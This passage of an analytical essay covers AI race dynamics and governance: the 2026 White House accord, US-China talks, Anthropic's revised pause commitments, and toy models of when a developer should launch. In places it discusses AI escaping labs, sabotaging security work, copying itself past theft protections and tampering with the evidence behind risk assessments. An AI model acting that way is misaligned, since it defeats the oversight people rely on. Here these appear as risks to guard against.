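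### The White House accord and outside evaluators

The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

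The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. They monitor their models during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord would have covered the failures that led to the attack on Hugging Face, including those of an unreleased model. But nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. A company could choose a lenient auditor and still comply.

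The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories' statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is a promise of internal safety. If the six companies honour the accord, it protects outsiders from their mistakes, but not from companies that did not sign, foreign projects or people with stolen models.

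The signatories accept that turning these steps into law may later make sense. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about early February 2027.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed three steps: put outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

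Amodei's first step addresses developers' own errors. Evaluators inside a laboratory can see models and incidents that the company hasn't made public, but they can protect outsiders only if they are free to report what they find. METR and Redwood's investigators accepted OpenAI's right to remove non-public information from their report. A company could also withdraw its invitation to evaluators, which would be harder if the law required it to invite them. The second and third steps deal with other people's AIs, because they would reduce the pressure to hurry and could extend limits to countries that might otherwise overtake a careful company. Anthropic could not carry out these steps alone because they need rivals' agreement.

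### The United States and China

In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, explained its aims in a speech that month. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

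The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the presidents agreed AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement.

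Better testing would help each country avoid errors in its own AIs, and a warning channel would help protect it from the other country's AIs. If rogue agents from one country attacked the other, a quick call might prevent retaliation. But the dialogue so far doesn't limit training or provide for inspections. It resembles the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, in which countries build confidence and share information before accepting limits.

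The next stage looks distant. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes chips and export controls as major unresolved disputes. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

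The chip restrictions could make a later treaty harder to verify. They keep advanced chips from China for now but also encourage it to build its own supply chain. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, inspectors will no longer be able to track almost every advanced chip through the same few companies.

American policy may change. The Republicans lost seats in the November elections, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But while Trump opposes such measures, supporters would need enough votes to override his veto.

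### Objections to common rules

One objection is that rules restrain only careful people. Scher and colleagues agree that this is a problem when one country acts alone. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

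The objection is strongest against rules that rely on good faith, such as the accord. It is weaker against chip controls, because a reckless company needs the same scarce hardware as a careful one and can't get it by ignoring the rules. But chip controls don't stop a criminal who already has a stolen model and enough computers to run it, so common rules reduce the need for defence but don't remove it.

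Rules can also concentrate power. The draft treaty would give two governments control of most of the world's AI chips through their inspectors and vetoes, and states would monitor researchers. Either government could misuse these powers against critics or competitors. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous because it could give between one and ten people control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards.

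Their comparison is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon and to obey those people. If superintelligence is far off, the treaty would create a system of surveillance decades before anyone needed it. Laws such as the EU's carry less of this risk because they regulate a few large companies and let courts overrule the regulator, but they offer much less protection against a secret or foreign project.

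The best argument for common rules is that without them, caution puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. In the race model, a team that takes more precautions than its rivals is more likely to lose. Anthropic delayed training new models by six weeks, which gave its competitors that time to catch up or move ahead. If every company had to delay by the same six weeks, none would fall behind as a result, and all would have more time to find faults.

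The rule has to be enforceable, or a company that secretly ignores it gains six weeks over those that comply. Suppose skipping the checks is worth 10 to a company, and it must pay a penalty of 50 if inspectors find out. If the chance of detection is one in five, the expected penalty equals the gain, so any higher chance removes the incentive to cheat. Inspectors can therefore protect careful companies from most competitors without catching every cheater. The penalty may not deter a project that expects to gain overwhelming power, since it would not expect anyone to be able to collect the fine. Governments have to stop such a project's training run before it finishes.

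## Where the two kinds of safety conflict and where they help each other

Until enforceable rules bind every project, a careful developer must decide how long to keep making its own AI safer while others continue developing theirs. Its own AI may cause a disaster if it launches too early, and another developer's may if it waits too long. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, called this the deployment problem in 2022. He described a trade-off between "action risk", the danger from what a developer deploys, and "inaction risk", the danger from what others deploy while it holds back. He compared developers to people racing through a minefield, where each wants to be ahead but anyone who steps on a mine may ruin things for everybody.

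### Yudkowsky's changing view of haste

Yudkowsky had already weighed these risks in 2001. He hoped that a Friendly AI would be clearly more trustworthy than any human before anyone launched it. To check this, programmers could hold "wisdom tournaments", in which a test version of the AI would have to make the right decisions despite false information, planted bugs and biases, no safeguards, and half its mind switched off.

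He could also imagine launching an AI that had proved less. He meant its design to correct its own errors, so even a bare version might complete itself as it became more intelligent. The decision would depend on how much safer waiting would make the AI, and how much waiting would increase the danger from war, engineered diseases or an Unfriendly AI. The project could go ahead if waiting would make the AI only slightly safer but the world much more dangerous.

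By 2008 he had taken a harder line. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalled building careful arguments for going full speed ahead without fully understanding the problem. In late 2002 he realised that his early plans, so far as they made sense, would have ended in disaster. He concluded that the risk had looked tolerable only because of his ignorance, since people who don't know the rules can't estimate the penalty for breaking them. When AI researchers said that careless projects would overtake a careful one, he suspected that losing the race felt real to them in a way that killing six billion people did not. An AI that is safer than its rivals may still kill everyone, so being the best available project was no protection either.

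Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win. Another reader replied that there is no point in finishing first unless the result is better than what the others would produce. Both may be right, in which case the careful project would probably finish too late if it waited for a solution and would gain nothing by launching without one, so it has to find some way to slow the others down.

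Yudkowsky later accepted far worse odds. In a remark that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes, he said he would take an AI that could carry out a pivotal task if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. By then he expected disaster by default, so even these odds looked like an improvement. The risk people will accept from their own AI therefore depends heavily on how much danger they expect from other people's AIs.

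### An illustration of the best delay

Some invented figures show how the two risks trade off. Suppose a project's AI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the project launches it today, and every six months of safety work halves that chance. Until the launch, rivals cause a disaster with probability *r* each month. A successful launch ends the danger from rivals. If the project waits *t* months, the total risk is

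1 − (1 − *r*)^*t* × (1 − 0.4 × 2^(−*t*/6)).

The expression (1 − *r*)^*t* is the chance that no rival causes a disaster before the launch, and the last bracket is the chance that the launch then succeeds.

| Delay | Project's own risk at launch | Total risk if *r* is 2% a month | Total risk if *r* is 0.5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 6 months | 20% | 29% | 22% |
| 9 months | 14% | **28%** | 18% |
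| 12 months | 10% | 29% | 15% |
| 20 months | 4% | 36% | **13%** |
| 36 months | 0.6% | 52% | 17% |

With the more dangerous rivals, a delay of nearly nine months gives the lowest total risk, about 28 per cent. With the less dangerous ones, the best delay is about 20 months, and the total risk is 13 per cent.

The project should keep waiting as long as another month of work removes more risk than rivals add. With *r* at 2 per cent, a seventh month of work lowers the project's own risk by 2.2 percentage points while rivals add about 1.6, but a tenth month lowers it by only 1.5 points while rivals add about 1.7. The best time to launch is when the project's own risk has fallen to about 15 per cent, whatever its starting level. A project that begins with a 99 per cent chance of disaster should therefore wait about 16 months. Launching three months too early or too late adds only about one percentage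 point to the total risk, so the exact date matters much less than avoiding an immediate launch or a very long delay.

### Questioning the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the project knows its own risk. If its true risk is 40 per cent but it believes the risk is 10, it will launch at once, because it thinks another month's work would remove only 1.1 points of risk while rivals would add 1.8. It then takes a 40 per cent risk when it could have reduced that to 28 by waiting. Hanson worried about leaders who are overconfident in this way, and Yudkowsky thought he had been such a person himself.

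The calculation also treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed. A rival that expects the project to launch in nine months may hurry to launch in eight, and it can justify this with the same formula by treating the project as the danger. Each project's haste then raises the other's estimate of *r*. Safety work may also take longer than assumed to halve the risk. If it takes a year instead of six months, the lowest possible total risk rises from 28 to 36 per cent.

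The most important assumption is that a successful launch ends the danger from rivals. No model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has released so far has stopped the other two from building more. If a launch removes only a quarter of the rivals' monthly risk of 2 per cent, the best delay rises from about nine months to between 19 and 20. If a launch removes none of it, the project loses no external safety by waiting and should keep waiting for as long as safety work helps.

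A danger is a reason to hurry a launch only if the launch would remove it. A developer that argues for hurrying because its rivals are careless should therefore be able to explain how its own AI would stop them, or at least protect people from them. If it cannot, hurrying only adds another danger, and its rivals' carelessness is a reason to work on defences and common rules.

### Limits and protective power

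Like the AI Nanny, any AI strong enough to stop others would be dangerous if its own goals were wrong. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes a range of ways people could lose control. At one end, an AI locked in a secure laboratory escapes and takes power by itself. At the other, people have already handed their companies, courts and armies to AIs, which then turn against them. The more power people hand over, the less an AI has to seize. For example, an AI that does most of a laboratory's security work can easily sabotage that work.

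Restricting an AI can reduce the danger from its own errors but also limit its ability to guard against other AIs. Carlsmith uses the word "handling" for a situation where people have built superintelligent agents but can't safely get the main benefits from them. They might use the agents only for mathematical research, or only in extremely restrictive surroundings. This avoids losing control of those agents, but a superintelligence that only proves theorems does not directly stop anyone else's AI.

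Even a developer that solves the alignment problem in Carlsmith's sense, and can safely use the main abilities of its superintelligent agents, may be unable to protect anybody. A rogue AI may already be loose, or the developer may have too small a share of the world's power compared with less cautious ones. Its safety methods may also take so much extra time and money, which researchers call the "alignment tax", that it falls behind when it tries to build stronger AIs. Carlsmith thinks this tax can be above zero as long as it is low enough, given the actual competition, to prevent a disaster.

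Suppose a project can choose between two versions of its AI. The limited version has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster and would prevent 30 per cent of the disasters that rivals would otherwise cause. The powerful version has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster and would prevent 90 per cent of them. If rivals would otherwise cause a disaster with probability *x*, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether is

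0.98 × (1 − 0.7*x*) with the limited version, and

0.85 × (1 − 0.1*x*) with the powerful one.

The powerful version is better only if *x* is above about 22 per cent. When *x* is 10 per cent, the total risk is 9 per cent with the limited version and 16 per cent with the powerful one. When *x* is 40 per cent, the total risks are 29 and 18 per cent. A project that exaggerates the danger from its rivals will therefore give its own AI too much power. Anything that reduces that danger, such as an enforced limit on training, makes it reasonable for the project to keep its own AI under tighter control.

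The conflict is less severe for some protective work. An AI can look for flaws in software, design a vaccine or check another developer's safety claims without controlling anything, because people can examine the results before they act on them. Carlsmith lists safe help against other people's incautious AIs as one of the "transition benefits" of superintelligence, along with help in governing AI and designing safer successors. He thinks AIs well short of superintelligence might provide enough of this help to improve the situation radically.

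Speed is the main obstacle to relying on such work alone. A corrigible AI that waits for people to approve each step can patch software over several weeks, but it may be too slow against an attack that takes minutes. Developers could give it narrow authority to act without approval in such cases. For example, it could disconnect a machine but not attack the machine that sent the malicious traffic. People would still decide on the most aggressive measures, and they may sometimes act too late.

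### Promises to pause that depend on rivals

Developers face the conflict over time when they decide what to promise in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, implicitly required the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

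Even then the promise had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version had a broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

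Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, since the total danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

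The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing, and they apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
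| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A close competitor with weak safeguards, or unclear evidence | No promise to delay |

The last row is the most dangerous situation and probably the most common. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It has since narrowed the gap in its promises a little. In its notes on the April 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) explained that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises don't cover. Outsiders can't hold it to that as they could to a fixed rule.

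It makes sense to pause while ahead, because waiting adds the least risk then. But the end of a lead is not in itself a good reason to launch. Suppose that in the earlier example no rival can cause a disaster for the first two months, and after that the risk that one will is 2 per cent a month. A project that launches as soon as its lead ends takes a 32 per cent risk. If it waits about six and a half months longer, its total risk, including the risk from rivals, falls to 25 per cent.

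A related clause in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can observe a release more easily than a competitor's private progress, so this condition is harder to invoke without evidence than one based on a lead. But the clause does not cover models that rivals never release, which can also do harm.

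A developer has a better case for judging its own risk against its rivals' when the danger is misuse than when it is loss of control. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company that offers the same help may add little harm. But a second AI that might escape its makers' control is an additional danger. If five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of an AI, the total risk is about 23 per cent. The fifth developer adds 4.1 points to the 18.5 that the other four have already created, nearly the 5 points it would add if it were the only one, so their risk doesn't excuse its own.

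Clauses of this kind can also weaken one another. If company A relaxes its safeguards because B has none, C may cite A when it relaxes its own. The clauses could also strengthen safeguards, since Anthropic promises to match competitors if they can all show strong protection. When two companies each promise to be careful if the other is, they may both end up careful or both careless, depending on whether each can prove its caution to the other.

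### The argument over version 3.0

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later viewed it more favourably. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought that an actual pause would have shown convincingly that the company took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments to act, whereas few people will react that way to a report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead. Finally, they feared that other developers would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

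Williams and Freund pointed out in the policy's favour that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and would now publish an overall risk assessment every three to six months, including for some unreleased models. The board and an independent trust must approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on comparison with competitors. The old policy had also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model was dangerous, because the admission would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They added that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

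Karnofsky defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

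In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky argued that political support for slowing AI was far weaker than he had hoped, and a third critic objected that developers help create that support. If competition was forcing Anthropic to abandon a useful safeguard, this critic wanted its leaders to say loudly that a pause was possible and desirable.

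The critics are right that the old promise gave outsiders little protection in the cases where they needed it, because the company could rewrite the promise when keeping it became too hard. But OpenAI's two pauses later in 2026 count against the claim that a developer can't realistically stop alone, although they lasted only days or weeks. Neither company has shown that it would accept the delay of many months that the illustration would require while a careless rival caught up.

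### Safety methods as a public good

A safety method that one project develops can reduce the danger from all the others. Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it, and markets tend to supply too little of them. The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied a classification by the economist Scott Barrett to Friendly AI, considering a future in which governments lead its development.

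The technical problem resembles defence against asteroids. If one country works out how to control an AI, that can be enough for everybody, because others can use the result. Avoiding a race resembles avoiding the use of nuclear weapons, because every country capable of building a superintelligence must hold back, and each has a reason not to. The same is true of sharing the benefits instead of keeping them for one country or political faction. AI Impacts therefore expected governments to make a serious attempt at the technical problem if they were not racing, and thought restraint would be harder.

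This is too optimistic about the technical problem in one respect, because a method gives external safety only if even the least careful project adopts it. That project is more likely to adopt a method that takes little time or improves its product, so researchers who want to improve external safety have reason to make good methods quicker to use as well as to invent better ones.

The earlier illustration shows how much a shared method could achieve. With *r* at 2 per cent, the lowest possible total risk is 28 per cent. If a new method makes the project's own safety work twice as fast, so that its risk halves every three months, the total falls to 20 per cent. If the method instead halves the rivals' monthly risk, the total also falls to 20 per cent. If the project shares the method and it does both, the total falls to 13 per cent, and the best delay is about ten months.

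Sharing safety research can also do harm, because some of it helps people build stronger AIs. Suppose the world needs another 1,000 units of research to build a safe powerful AI, but only 200 to build any powerful AI. A paper that contributes three units to safety and one to capability completes 0.3 per cent of the remaining safety work and 0.5 per cent of the remaining capability work, so it advances capability proportionally more than safety. To avoid that, it would have to contribute at least five units to safety for each unit of capability. Nobody can measure research this precisely, but the comparison shows why Karnofsky recommended sharing information selectively. Tests for dangerous behaviour, reports of accidents and ways to contain an AI are generally good to publish. A training method that makes models both more obedient and much more capable needs more thought before it is published.

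### Security against theft

Protecting a model from theft also serves both kinds of safety. It keeps the model away from attackers and preserves the owner's lead, and many of the same measures restrict the AI itself. In its plans for stronger security, Anthropic described requiring several people to approve access to a model's parameters, granting that access only temporarily, and planting fake parameters to detect intruders. To copy itself to an outside computer, an AI would have to get past these measures too. Version 3.0 also commits the company to keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.

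Strong security is expensive, and competition affects how much of it developers promise. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect its most capable models at roughly RAND's Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level attackers. The company once presented this level as its own commitment. It adds that developers under a credible common safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their models, so common rules could reduce the cost of security as well as the pressure to hurry.

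Secrecy can weaken internal safety, however, by reducing the number of people who can notice a mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic replaced its requirement to share unredacted risk reports with all regular staff with a minimum of 200 employees, because some of the information was too sensitive to share throughout a fast-growing company. Other regular staff still receive reports with minimal redactions, and outside reviewers may still see the full text during a review. This seems a reasonable compromise as long as the people who see the full reports include some with no stake in a quick launch.

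### Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint

Carlsmith's model of AI safety brings these measures together. Each developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a *safety range*, the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. It avoids losing control as long as the frontier stays within the range. This depends on three factors:

- Safety progress extends the range and makes it cheaper to stay within it.
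- Risk evaluation shows where the range ends.
- Capability restraint keeps the frontier from moving past that point.

He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are coated in a slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime safely, a weak torch for finding it, and the ability to stand still until they have cleared the way. A better lamp doesn't help explorers who can't see the slime or won't stop walking.

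With several developers, one may have a short safety range, poor judgement or no restraint, and each may fear what the others will gain by taking risks. A careful developer can still help the others by sharing methods that extend their safety range, publishing evidence that helps them recognise a danger, and supporting agreements that reduce what they lose by holding back. Good risk evaluation is especially useful, because the evidence a developer uses to decide when to stop can also convince its rivals and their governments. Carlsmith acknowledges that the model is highly simplified. For example, it treats capability as a single quantity, although an AI may be safe to use in medicine and dangerous to use in hacking.

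He argues that developers should use AI itself to strengthen all three factors. His main example is an automated alignment researcher, an AI that helps people make more advanced AIs safe. AI could also improve forecasts of risk, or help countries negotiate, monitor and enforce a pause. He doubts AI would help much with a pause if the obstacle is a lack of political will rather than technical means.

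AI labour reduces the total risk only if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up dangerous work. Suppose that in the illustration AI makes both twice as fast. The project's own risk now halves every three months, but rivals have about a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster each month. The best delay falls from almost nine months to just over four, and the total risk is still 28 per cent. If the project uses its AIs mainly for safety and its rivals do not speed up, the total falls to 20 per cent. How developers divide their AIs' time between safety and capability therefore matters more than how much research the AIs can do.

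Developers also need to trust the results. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic warns that AIs may soon do much of the research behind their own risk assessments, and may be able to deceive people and manipulate evidence. It wants developers to analyse carefully whether AIs could have tampered with the evidence the developers rely on most. This analysis takes people's time and slows the work, but a false assurance from an automated researcher could lead a project, and every rival that trusts the same result, to launch a dangerous AI.
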